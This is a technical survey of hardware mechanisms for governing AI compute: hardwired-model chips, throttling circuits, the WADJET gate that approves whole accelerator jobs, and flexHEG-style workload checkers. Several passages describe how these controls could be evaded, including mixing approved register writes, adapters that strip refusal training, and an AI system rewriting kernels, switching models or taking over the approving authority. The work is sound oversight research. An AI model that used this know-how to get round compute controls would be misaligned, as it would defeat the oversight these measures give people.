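In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas introduced the HC1, a working chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built in. Co-founder Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The chip is fast largely because it doesn't have to fetch the model's weights. At 16 bits per weight, a GPU normally has to read 16 gigabytes for each token. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 210 tokens a second for one user unless it compresses the weights or uses other shortcuts.

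The HC1 compresses its weights to three and six bits, and Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality. Its model was also old by the time the chip appeared. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) dates it to July 2024. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months, and CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change. It also says the second-generation HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters. At that capacity, a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips.

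Bajic presents the HC1 only as a way to reduce cost and delay. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) asks whether, as a safety measure, a chip could be made to run only specific models, which would rule out both training and the use of unapproved models. She wrote the essay as a technical governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. She writes that chips with fixed weights are "theoretically possible" but would have severely restricted uses and need a specialized manufacturing process. She expects them to fall short of what the industry needs, because model designs change often and demand varies.

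The HC1 had already shown four months earlier that hardware built to run only one model was possible. The objection that such hardware is inflexible is stronger, but Liu and colleagues partly answer it. A language model can translate, write code and answer questions without any change to its weights, so a chip limited to one model can still do many kinds of work. The chips would suit a company that needs the same model in large quantities for a year or more, but would be a poor fit for one that replaces its best model every few months.

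The limit is also only partial. Users of the HC1 can change the length of text that the model considers and add low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights whose output the chip adds to that of the hardwired weights. An adapter can change a model's behaviour substantially, and can remove much of its training to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues' current design is stricter because it does not support adapters, which they list as future work. A government that wanted to approve models one by one would have to approve the adapters too, or require chips that do not support them.

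Even without adapters, fixed weights determine which model runs, but they don't limit what people use it for. The model can still write harmful code for another computer to execute. If researchers discover a dangerous behaviour in the model after manufacture, nobody can correct the weights, so the owner has to filter the model's output or replace the chip.

A hardwired chip limits only what it runs itself, so a GPU in the same system could run any other model. AMD (2026), a maker of processors and GPUs, announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The purchase closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion in conditional payments, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

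### Limits on kind and limits on amount

The HC1 runs only one model but runs it very fast, so it tightly limits the kind of work it can do and only loosely limits the amount. Many other hardware limits allow every operation but restrict its speed or the memory available to it. People can get around a limit on the kind of work if permitted operations can be combined to do the forbidden work, and they can get around a limit on the amount by using more chips or waiting longer.

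In February 2021, NVIDIA announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed, without slowing other work. At the time, miners were buying graphics cards faster than NVIDIA could supply them to video-game players. The company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

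In March 2021 NVIDIA mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. In May it extended a revised limiter to new versions of other cards. By August, mining software could reach about 70% of full speed on those cards, and by May 2022 it could reach full speed. Ethereum ended mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

The limiter had an easier task than a limit on AI would have. It had to recognize one published algorithm that changed very little, and its opponents were mostly hobbyists and small businesses that stood to earn a few dollars a day from each card. It still lasted only about a year. AI workloads are much more varied, and the people or systems trying to disguise them could have far more to gain.

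Limits are simpler when they do not have to recognize anything. US export controls restrict the sale of chips to certain countries based on a score for arithmetic speed. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The October 2023 rules required a licence for chips that scored 4,800 or more, and for some slower ones.

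NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay below those limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 2,400, which makes it much worse than an H100 for training. But it reads memory faster than an H100, at 4,000 gigabytes a second, so by the same calculation as before it could write up to 250 tokens a second for a single user with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the H100's 210. In April 2025 the US government also required licences for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

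A limit on memory or arithmetic speed applies to each chip separately, so a buyer can compensate by buying more chips. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND proposed letting each chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of others. The owner could then run models on a small group of chips but could not easily combine thousands for training.

### Slowing a chip while it runs

Permanent caps do not help an owner who wants to run the most capable models at full speed and restrain them only when something goes wrong. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, Princeton University, 2026) proposes circuits for this purpose. The paper treats the AI system as a possible adversary that can run code, rewrite its own kernels and interact with the operating system. The circuits have no interface that software can reach.

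One study tested ten candidate controls in a detailed simulation of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. Most of the controls act on memory. Each of the GPU's processors has a small memory of its own, called shared memory. An interconnect links the processors to the L2 cache, a larger on-chip store that they all use, and beyond that is the main memory, DRAM. The workloads were matrix multiplications with sizes typical of current language models. One represented prefill, in which a model processes the many tokens of a prompt at once, and the other represented decode, in which it writes its answer one token at a time.

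The table shows how much performance each workload lost when a control cut a resource to an eighth or made a delay eight times as long.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |
| L2 clock | 70% | 30% |
| DRAM clock | 60% | 68% |
| L2 delay (chosen) | 3% | 80% |
| DRAM delay | 12% | 36% |
| Shared-memory access rate (chosen) | 63% | 17% |
| L2 response rate (chosen) | 66% | 19% |
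| DRAM bus width | 34% | 51% |
| L2 size, by number of sets | 71% | 1% |
| L2 size, by slots in each set (chosen) | 80% | 3% |

The columns differ because the two phases use memory differently. Prefill uses each piece of data many times, so it slows down when the cache is too small to hold that data, but it has enough other work to do during a delay. Decode does little arithmetic on each piece of data and spends much of its time waiting, so a longer delay slows it directly.

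Ma and Forzani chose four controls that were effective, predictable and cheap to build. They rejected the clock controls because these slow everything on the chip. Cutting the number of sets in the cache gave erratic results, since some larger cuts reduced performance less than smaller ones. Three of the chosen controls each need about 5,000 to 11,000 one-bit storage cells, a tiny addition to a GPU, and the shared-memory control needs none.

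The controls also act quickly. In prefill, performance settled at its new level within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The slowest case takes about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, although the paper gives it as roughly 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.

Ma and Forzani ran six programs unrelated to language models, from areas such as graphics and scientific computing. The four controls slowed these programs much less than they slowed the targeted workloads, except for one scientific program that relies on shared memory. Switching off some of the GPU's processors, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

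An 80% loss of performance makes the work take five times as long. That could give people time to investigate, but the system can still finish the task. Five throttled chips could also do about as much as one at full speed if the work divides well, so throttling is most useful if the same signal reaches every chip the system can use. Ma and Forzani leave open what would send that signal, but suggest either a cryptographically verified command from a trusted authority or a circuit on the chip that detects dangerous behaviour, though no such circuit exists yet.

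They also argue that an AI system could not recover much speed by rewriting its kernels, because the kernels they tested already adapt well to the available hardware. This is a prediction, since they did not test kernels rewritten for a throttled chip. Their results show that the choice of control depends on the workload. The L2 delay is effective when a model writes a small number of texts at once but loses its effect as the number grows past roughly 500 to 1,000. The chip would then need one of the prefill controls, and whoever operates the throttle would have to notice the change or apply several controls together.

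The system could also switch to a smaller model to maintain its speed. Ma and Forzani count this as a success, because a smaller model is less capable. The amount of protection depends on how capable small models are by then.

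## Approving a whole job before any of it runs

Throttles and missing circuits limit how fast a chip can compute and what it can compute, but they don't control which of the possible jobs it does next. On the simple accelerator described earlier, the 12 register writes that make up a job determine that, and no circuit checks whether the 12 belong together.

### Permitted writes, unapproved job

One remedy is to check each write against a list of permitted registers and values. El-Hadedy cites a 2021 design called AKER, which puts a small checker in front of each component that can send requests over the chip's internal bus. The checker permits or refuses each access individually and adds only one clock cycle. But checking writes one at a time can't prevent a harmful combination of writes that are each permitted.

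Suppose an owner has approved two matrix multiplications. Job A reads private records at address 1000, uses weights at address 2000 and writes its result to a protected buffer at address 3000. Job B reads public text at 5000, uses weights at 6000 and writes to 7000, a buffer whose contents another program sends over the internet. Hostile software sends the first four writes of job A, which set the input and weight addresses, and then the last eight writes of job B. The accelerator processes the private records and puts the result in the outgoing buffer. Each of the 12 writes is on the list of approved writes, but nobody approved combining them into this job.

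A cryptographic check on each write does not solve the problem either, because software can still combine writes from two approved jobs. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model with 1,000 pairs of approved jobs that had random addresses and sizes. Each job was a list of 12 writes. For each pair, the software sent the first writes of one job followed by the remaining writes of the other, trying all 11 places to split the list. Every write carried a valid authentication tag showing that it came from an approved job. In 8,000 of the 11,000 attempts, the model accelerator started in a configuration that nobody had approved.

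The 73% follows from the job format. The last three writes (two control settings and the start bit) are the same in every job, so a split after the ninth, tenth or eleventh write produces one of the two approved jobs. The other eight splits always produce an unapproved job. The result shows mixing works reliably under this rule, but the 73% is not an attacker's chance of success on other hardware.

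Numbering the writes prevents software from running a mix of two jobs only if the numbers have to be consecutive. If each number only has to be higher than the last, software can jump from the fourth write of job A to the fifth write of a later job B, and the mixed job still starts. Even with consecutive numbering, the first writes of job A are already in the registers when the check fails. On this accelerator the harm would probably be small, since the next complete job overwrites them. It could be greater on a device where some settings take effect as soon as they arrive.

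When the model instead checked each whole job before passing on any of it, it blocked every write from all 11,000 mixed jobs. El-Hadedy calls the property behind this result job-atomic release. It means the accelerator's registers receive writes only as part of a job an authority issued, in the order the authority chose. No job is released twice or after a later one. A gate between the processor and the accelerator has to meet three conditions to provide this.

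1. The gate is the only bus path from the processor to the accelerator's registers.
2. No part of a job reaches the accelerator until the gate has verified the whole job.
3. The gate marks a job as used before it starts releasing it.

The first condition applies Anderson's rule that a monitor must always be invoked to a single device. The other two add a waiting period and a memory, and a checker for individual writes has neither.

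### How the gate handles a job

El-Hadedy built such a gate, named WADJET, on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An ordinary Arm processor on the same chip runs the operating system and submits work to the accelerator. The authority that approves jobs runs on a separate board, connected over a network. A job goes through seven steps.

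1. **The authority composes the job.** At setup, the accelerator's board registers the addresses of its three data buffers, and the authority accepts no changes afterwards. For each job, the authority combines those addresses with matrix sizes that it holds itself. Each of the 12 writes takes eight bytes, four for the register's address and four for the value, so the job is 96 bytes long.
2. **The authority seals it.** It gives the job a sequence number, encrypts the 96 bytes and computes a 128-bit tag. The cipher is Ascon-AEAD128, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2025 for small devices. Only the authority and the gate hold the secret key needed to compute a valid tag. Any change to the job or its number makes the tag invalid.
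3. **The processor delivers it.** Software copies the sealed job into the gate's input registers and asks the gate to start. It cannot read the job or make a useful change to it.
4. **The gate decrypts it into quarantine.** Ciphers of this type produce decrypted data before they finish checking the tag, so a forged job that was passed on at once could already be in the registers when the check fails. To prevent this, the gate keeps the decrypted writes in a separate buffer, and no wire leads directly from the cipher to the accelerator.
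5. **The gate checks the tag and the number.** The number must be higher than any the gate has accepted since its last reset.
6. **The gate uses up the approval.** It stores the new number in a 64-bit register.
7. **The gate writes to the accelerator.** It sends the 12 writes one at a time and waits for each acknowledgement. The start bit goes last.

While the gate works on a job, it ignores any attempt to replace the job or the key.

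Suppose job 42 causes a bus error on its seventh write. The gate stops, which leaves the accelerator partly configured but not running. The gate has already recorded the job's number, so software cannot send job 42 again and the authority has to issue a new approval. If the gate recorded the number only at the end, software that interrupted it just after the start bit might be able to run the same job twice.

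The gate allows gaps in the job numbers. If software submits job 43 before job 42, the gate releases 43 and from then on refuses 42. Software can therefore prevent approved work from running but can't repeat or reorder it. A trusted restart sets the stored number back to zero and loads a new key, so jobs sealed before the restart fail the tag check.

Because each approval works only once, the authority controls the amount of work as well as the kind. The test model needs 210 jobs for one pass, so an authority that seals 210 jobs permits only one pass. But the approvals don't expire, so software could store sealed jobs and run them much later, if it kept them in order and the gate had not restarted in the meantime.

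Some designs make approvals reusable. El-Hadedy describes GR-T, which records every register access of a GPU workload, signs the recording and lets a small trusted program replay it many times. This is closer to an ordinary permission list and would need far fewer approvals for a model that repeats the same jobs all day, but it gives up control over how much work the chips do.

The authority decides which pairs of addresses and values make up an acceptable job. The gate passes these pairs on without interpreting them and contains no list of permitted operations. This keeps the gate simple, and it could work with any accelerator whose jobs are lists of up to 32 register writes ending with a start bit. But the authority is a second computer running its own software. An AI system that took over the authority could approve any job, so it has to meet Anderson's conditions too.

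### Evidence from the hardware

El-Hadedy tested the gate with the layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Each of its 30 layers needs seven matrix multiplications, which makes 210 jobs per pass. Over 100 passes, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. For 1,980 of them, a comparison with a software reference confirmed that the accelerator's output was exactly right.

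El-Hadedy tested attacks at all 210 positions in the model, making six kinds of change ten times each. One kind altered the tag, three each altered one of the job's addresses, and the other two altered the matrix sizes and the control settings. The tag check stopped all 12,600 altered jobs. In another 2,100 attacks, El-Hadedy resent a job that had already run. Those jobs still had valid tags, but the sequence check stopped them. After each of the 14,700 refusals, the gate released a fresh approved job without a restart, so an attacker could not use refused jobs to jam it.

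In a separate test, the accelerator's output fed a program that was updating the model's weights. None of a further 5,880 refused attempts changed the weights, version counters or training logs.

The tests have two gaps. Software cannot read the accelerator's registers through the gate, so the result of each attack came from the gate's own status register. The hardware tests also left out mixed jobs. All approved jobs on a board had the same three addresses, so a mixture could have differed from an approved job only in its sizes.

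A formal proof fills much of both gaps. El-Hadedy stated 33 properties of the gate's design, plus 72 checks on individual words in its buffers, and used an automatic solver to prove them by induction. Induction shows that the properties hold after a reset, and that if they hold in one clock cycle, they also hold in the next. The proof covers every possible sequence of inputs, including ones that are hard to produce in a test, such as a write that arrives during the few microseconds when the gate is busy.

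Among other things, the proof establishes that:

- the gate sends a write only after the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag and the job's number has passed the sequence check;
- the stored number only ever increases, and already includes the current job when the first write goes out;
- the contents of a job cannot change between the check and the last write;
- nobody can change a locked key without a reset.

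Together these properties rule out mixing, because everything the gate releases at one time comes from a single sealed job. To check that the properties were strict enough, El-Hadedy added 12 faults to the design, one at a time. One fault, for example, was a missing comparison of sequence numbers. The proof failed each time, as it should.

The proof assumes that the cipher circuit could output anything. It therefore holds even if the cipher malfunctions, but it does not show that the cipher detects forged tags. The evidence for that is the cipher's published analysis and a match with NIST's test values. The proof applies to the design's source code in the hardware language Verilog, not to the finished circuit that the design tools produced from it. It also assumes one reset at the beginning and none afterwards.

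### Size and delay

The gate uses 3,965 lookup tables, the small configurable units that make up an FPGA's logic. This is about 7% of the chip and three quarters of what the accelerator itself uses. The gate is large relative to the accelerator only because the accelerator is tiny, and a gate of similar size would be negligible on a data-centre GPU.

Starting a job takes about 13 microseconds with the gate and 3 without it. Most of the difference comes from the processor, which makes 51 register writes to deliver a sealed job, compared with 12 to start an unsealed one. The gate takes less than 4 microseconds to decrypt and check the job and write it to the accelerator. The delay does not depend on the size of the matrices. In the tests, a typical job ran for 0.7 or 2.1 milliseconds, depending on its type, so the gate added between 0.5% and 1.4% to the running time.

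El-Hadedy did not measure the time the authority needs to seal a job and send it over the network, so these figures leave it out. If the processor had to wait for a network reply before each job, that wait could easily be longer than the delay from the gate. An authority that knows which model is running could avoid most of the waiting by sealing the jobs for the next pass in advance, but software would then hold a stock of unused approvals.

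### What the gate depends on

The guarantee assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA and that trusted software loads and locks the key. These assumptions are hard to meet on this family of chips, because software on the processor can normally reset the FPGA's logic, change its clock or load a different configuration. Hostile software with that access could reset the gate, load its own key and seal any job. It could also load a configuration that connects the processor directly to the accelerator.

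A finished product would have to reserve these controls for TrustZone, a part of the Arm processor that the ordinary operating system cannot enter. The prototype does not do this. Instead, an ordinary setup program loads and locks its key. The tests therefore show how the gate behaves when nobody misuses the controls. If a manufacturer built the gate into a chip as a permanent circuit, software could no longer replace it, but the reset and the key would still need protection.

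Besides physical attacks, El-Hadedy excludes attempts to disturb the circuit with faults and leaks through side channels such as power consumption.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the data in memory. The gate fixes where the accelerator reads and writes and how much, but the processor's software still fills the input and weight buffers, so an approved job can run on unapproved inputs or weights.

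The gate accepts the next job as soon as the accelerator has acknowledged the last write of the current one, without waiting for the computation to finish. The software in the experiments did wait, but hostile software could submit a second approved job while the first was still running. Depending on when the accelerator reads its registers, the second job's addresses might then affect the first job's computation, which would bring back the mixing problem. El-Hadedy leaves to future work a gate that waits for the accelerator to finish.

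### Other places to make the check

Most related designs instead let a customer run sensitive work on a machine that someone else controls, such as a cloud provider's server. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 such designs in *SoK* and sorted them by whether the controlling part is on the host processor, on or near the accelerator, or divided between the two. They found that few are in practical use, largely because they require trust in too much code or fit only particular combinations of chips. Three of the designs are useful comparisons because each makes its check in a different place.

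| Design | Where the check is | What it checks at once | Protects data in memory | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADJET | Circuit between processor and accelerator | A whole job | No | About 10 microseconds per job |
| ShEF | Circuit around the accelerator | One register write | Yes | Almost none for registers alone; up to 3.8 times the run time with memory protection |
| Graviton | Inside a modified GPU | A group of commands | Yes | 17–33%, partly emulated |
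| CAGE | Trusted software on the processor | A whole task | Yes | 0.6–5.3% on a GPU; 9.6–16.3% on an FPGA |

The slowdowns are not directly comparable, because the designs run on different devices and protect different things.

*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) describes a circuit called the Shield that surrounds an accelerator on a cloud provider's FPGA. The customer encrypts each command, the provider's software passes it along, and the Shield decrypts it, checks its tag and stores the value in the accelerator's register. The accelerator can therefore hold part of a job before the rest has arrived. El-Hadedy notes that the published design describes no counter for these register messages, which corresponds to the weakest rule in the mixing experiment. The experiment modelled that rule but did not attack ShEF itself.

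ShEF provides several protections that the gate lacks. It encrypts and authenticates the accelerator's data in external memory, and it assumes that attackers may have physical access to the FPGA, though not to the inside of the chip package. Before sending any data, the customer receives cryptographic proof of which accelerator design the FPGA has loaded. A small trusted program then monitors the ports that an attacker could use to change that design. The gate's own configuration needs this kind of protection. Even without memory protection, ShEF's Shield uses about three times as many lookup tables as the gate.

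**Graviton** (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) puts the check inside the GPU, in the command processor, which fetches queued commands. Software submits commands in groups. A group that launches a kernel contains the address of the kernel's code, its starting point, its parameters and the number of threads. The application encrypts and tags each group, and the command processor verifies it. A counter reveals dropped, repeated or reordered groups. El-Hadedy considers Graviton the design that works most like the gate, but it requires a change to the GPU.

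Graviton also guards against a hostile driver that keeps an approved address in a command but changes what is stored there. A driver can normally do this because it controls the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory. In Graviton, the driver has to send page table changes through the command processor, which blocks any change that would give one protected application's memory to another. The command processor can also compute a digest, a short fingerprint of a range of memory, so that the application can confirm that its kernel arrived intact.

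Volos and colleagues could not alter a real command processor, so they emulated the new functions in software. They estimated that a dedicated circuit would cut the time to decrypt a group of commands from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted about 9,300 kernel launches for each token from OLMoE, so small delays add up. WADJET's checks take ten microseconds per launch and would add about 93 milliseconds per token if they ran one after another, about twice the time launching already takes. At 30 nanoseconds, decryption would add about 0.3 milliseconds.

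Commercial GPUs now have some of the parts needed to approve a whole job before it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential computing system for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A security processor on the GPU decrypts and verifies what the host sends. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the protection covers all command buffers, kernels and data passing between the host processor and the GPU.

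But NVIDIA's system trusts the software that submits the jobs. It protects a customer's virtual machine, a self-contained operating system with its own encrypted memory, from the rest of the host. The virtual machine shares keys with the GPU and can launch any kernel. An AI system running inside it would therefore be trusted, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also effectively defeats the GPU's protection. To limit what the submitting software can run, NVIDIA would have to let a separate authority hold the keys for launching work, as in WADJET.

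**CAGE**, described in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), does the check in software, so it needs no new circuits. It relies on the monitor, the most privileged program on recent Arm processors, which the hardware isolates from the operating system. The untrusted driver prepares a stub task with the right structure but none of the sensitive data. The customer supplies a signature that covers the code, the descriptions of the data buffers and the expected order of tasks.

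When the stub is ready, the monitor blocks all other access to the accelerator's registers. It verifies the signature, replaces the empty buffers with the real ones and confirms that the accelerator contains no other hidden task. It writes the start command itself, and only after these steps. This meets WADJET's second condition, and the check for hidden tasks also addresses the overlap that WADJET leaves unresolved. CAGE's protection against replaying old tasks is weaker. Wang and colleagues suggest version numbers for this purpose but, as El-Hadedy notes, did not build them.

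CAGE adds about 1,400 lines of code to the monitor, few enough to examine closely. But that code shares a processor with the software it restrains and handles every task, so a bug in it could let an unapproved job run. WADJET uses trusted software only to load the key and guard the controls, and a bug in the operating system or driver cannot release a job.

On a GPU, a gate like WADJET would need to verify a job's code, as CAGE and Graviton do. The circuits in WADJET's accelerator can only multiply matrices, so 12 values describe nearly everything about a job except its data. A GPU's launch command gives only the address of a kernel, whose instructions are in memory, so a gate that verified the command alone would start whatever program the software had put at that address. CAGE's signature and Graviton's digest both tie the approval to the exact code, which works for kernels the issuer has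 already seen. A new kernel needs either a fresh approval or a checker that can judge the program's content.

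## Programmable checkers that decide which workloads may run

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would use a small processor beside the accelerator to check unfamiliar kernels against general rules, so that nobody would have to approve each one. The rules are software, so whoever controls them can change what the accelerator may do without replacing the chip.

### Dalrymple's concept and its revision

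David "Davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, which was stricter than later versions. Each device would enforce, without outside help, a set of rules that several countries had agreed on. It would send no reports, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit future rules, so that nobody could later add a reporting requirement. The concept depended on software with no bugs and an enclosure that nobody could break. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept, Davidad defends the assumption about software by citing HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. He says the project showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs.

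The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* breaks the concept into components, including an accelerator interlock that would make executable instructions pass through a compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. The memo requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware, which a hard-wired permission list would not allow.

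By April 2025 Dalrymple and colleagues had relaxed the plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concluded that early versions probably could not achieve all of it. A chip cannot observe intent, and many safety properties are not defined precisely enough to check automatically. The technology would also be too new to trust completely, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of owners and locations. Limiting future rules would require a formal definition of terms such as "backdoor" and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct.

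The revised proposal therefore has two modes. In one, the device blocks work that breaks the rules. In the other, it only produces signed certificates about the work it has done, which the owner can show to a regulator or another government. Only the first mode resembles a permission list, but both need the same hardware and the same ways of judging a workload.

### The interlock and the enclosure

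*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how to engineer the compliance processor, which it calls the guarantee processor. This processor would be much simpler than the accelerator. Its makers could publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets, and inspectors could compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another safeguard is to install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the result that at least two of them agree on.

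The processor can't be too simple, though. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to double-check one of the 192 processors in a Blackwell GPU, and it also has to run whatever rules the issuers send it. El-Hadedy's WADJET gate was simple enough to allow a formal proof, but a programmable checker will have more trouble meeting Anderson's condition that a monitor be small enough to test completely. Whether it meets that condition has to be reassessed each time the rules change.

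In the interlock design, the guarantee processor controls the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, so adapting the design to a new chip takes less help from the chipmaker. It also monitors what accelerators send one another. Petrie and Aarne consider this monitoring essential, because each accelerator on its own may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

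The interlock encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure, and only accelerators with the right key can read it. By controlling the keys, the guarantee processors control which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 from three figures:

- Encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations.
- The links between GPUs carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, so encryption needs about 67.5 trillion operations a second.
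- The chip can perform 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so encryption would use about 3% of its computing power.

By the same method, encrypting all traffic to the GPU's main memory would take about 11% of computing power, and encrypting traffic over the slower connection to the rest of the server about 0.5%. Dedicated encryption circuits might need less. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with strong support from the top. If using 3% of computing power to encrypt traffic between GPUs raises costs by roughly 3%, that encryption would be too expensive in typical cases but acceptable in the other two.

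For a version that other companies could add to existing servers, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own controllers as a security boundary. But a GPU usually receives its jobs from the host processor in the same server, without going through the network controller. A checker in the network controller could cut a GPU off from other servers, but it couldn't hold back a local job as the memo's interlock would. It would have to learn about local jobs by reading the GPU's memory, and Petrie and Aarne leave open how to ensure those readings are genuine.

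The secure enclosure protects both chips from people with physical access. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough for certificates about past work. Enforcing rules on future work requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a broken seal won't deter an owner willing to violate an agreement openly. Its sensors, such as a conductive mesh in the walls, detect an intrusion, and the device then erases its keys or destroys the accelerator.

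Such enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure must let heat escape while keeping tools out. Repairs are also difficult, because ideally nobody would ever open the enclosure. One enclosure for a whole rack is easier to design than one for each chip, but the more chips it contains, the sooner one will fail. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

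### Judging a workload from logs and measurements

The simplest way to judge a workload is to keep records for an auditor. The guarantee processor would take snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and store a digest of each. Later, the developer would give the auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. Petrie and Aarne consider this relatively easy to build, but it exposes the developer's secrets, takes a lot of skilled labour, and finds violations only after they have happened.

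Automated scanning avoids most of the labour. Software on the guarantee processor classifies workloads from signs such as power use, memory use and communication between accelerators, and developers don't have to change their programs. But because it recognizes typical patterns rather than the computation itself, it can raise false alarms. A developer might then have to reveal a secret project to prove that it was permitted. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting the developer reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless workload. They also suggest that a locally run language model could examine the kernels and usage records for disguised work.

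In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a checker could identify workloads from electric current alone. They clamped a probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They also disguised training in four ways and tested whether a classifier could detect each disguise after learning from the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule.

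*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that works like a permission list. It learned only what permitted work looks like (here, inference and idling) and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The tests used one GPU and a small model with 168 million weights.

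At one false alarm every 8.8 GPU-hours, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because this estimate is based on a single alarm. A system that blocked work automatically would need a far lower rate than one that only flagged work for an inspector.

Kimpson's results also support Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that omissions from a permission list are easy to notice. When the sample of permitted work left out idling, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When the sample wrongly included some training, the detector could miss hidden training and raise no alarms on permitted work.

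*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the edge of the cluster instead. A "Secure Gateway Device" would tap all traffic entering and leaving the cluster and process it for later verification. The design is schematic and leaves others to decide which workloads to allow.

### A library of operations that the checker can verify

Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on having programs declare what they compute and having the guarantee processor verify those declarations. Each declaration describes one basic operation on blocks of memory or one transfer of data. Together the declarations form a compute graph, a record of every step that produced each piece of data.

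Petrie and Aarne suggest a library of predefined operations that the guarantee processor can check. Each entry could specify the sizes and number formats of the inputs and outputs. The library could be fairly short because accelerators are specialized. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly perform array operations, basic arithmetic, and a few functions such as exponentials. Petrie and Aarne also consider letting developers describe operations in a general programming language such as C, which would cover more cases but need much more care over security.

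The library would become a permission list if the guarantee processor refused any operation that a program could not declare from it. An important advantage over a list of approved kernels is that developers could keep improving their kernels without new approval, because each library entry specifies what an operation computes but not how. For example, the matrix multiplication in cuBLAS and a faster version from *CUDA-L2* are different kernels that would each need approval on a kernel list, but they are the same operation in the library.

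The multiplication of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices shows how a check might work.

1. **Declare.** The program declares that it will multiply block A by block B and store the result in block C, using 16-bit numbers.
2. **Look up.** The guarantee processor confirms that the library contains this operation for these sizes and this format.
3. **Run.** The accelerator computes the product with whatever kernel the developer chose.
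4. **Sample.** The guarantee processor picks 300 of the 16.8 million numbers in C at random. It recomputes each one from a row of A and a column of B, and compares the results.

The sampling takes about 1/56,000 of the multiplications in the full product. If the accelerator had done something else and 1% of the numbers in C were wrong, the check would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one number were wrong, the check would almost always miss it.

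The comparison has to allow small differences, because different chips round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system for checking training and inference that a customer has paid for. The customer reruns selected blocks of the computation in a secure environment. Digests must match exactly to show that nobody has altered the recorded data, but the recomputed numbers only have to fall within a tolerance that depends on the number format.

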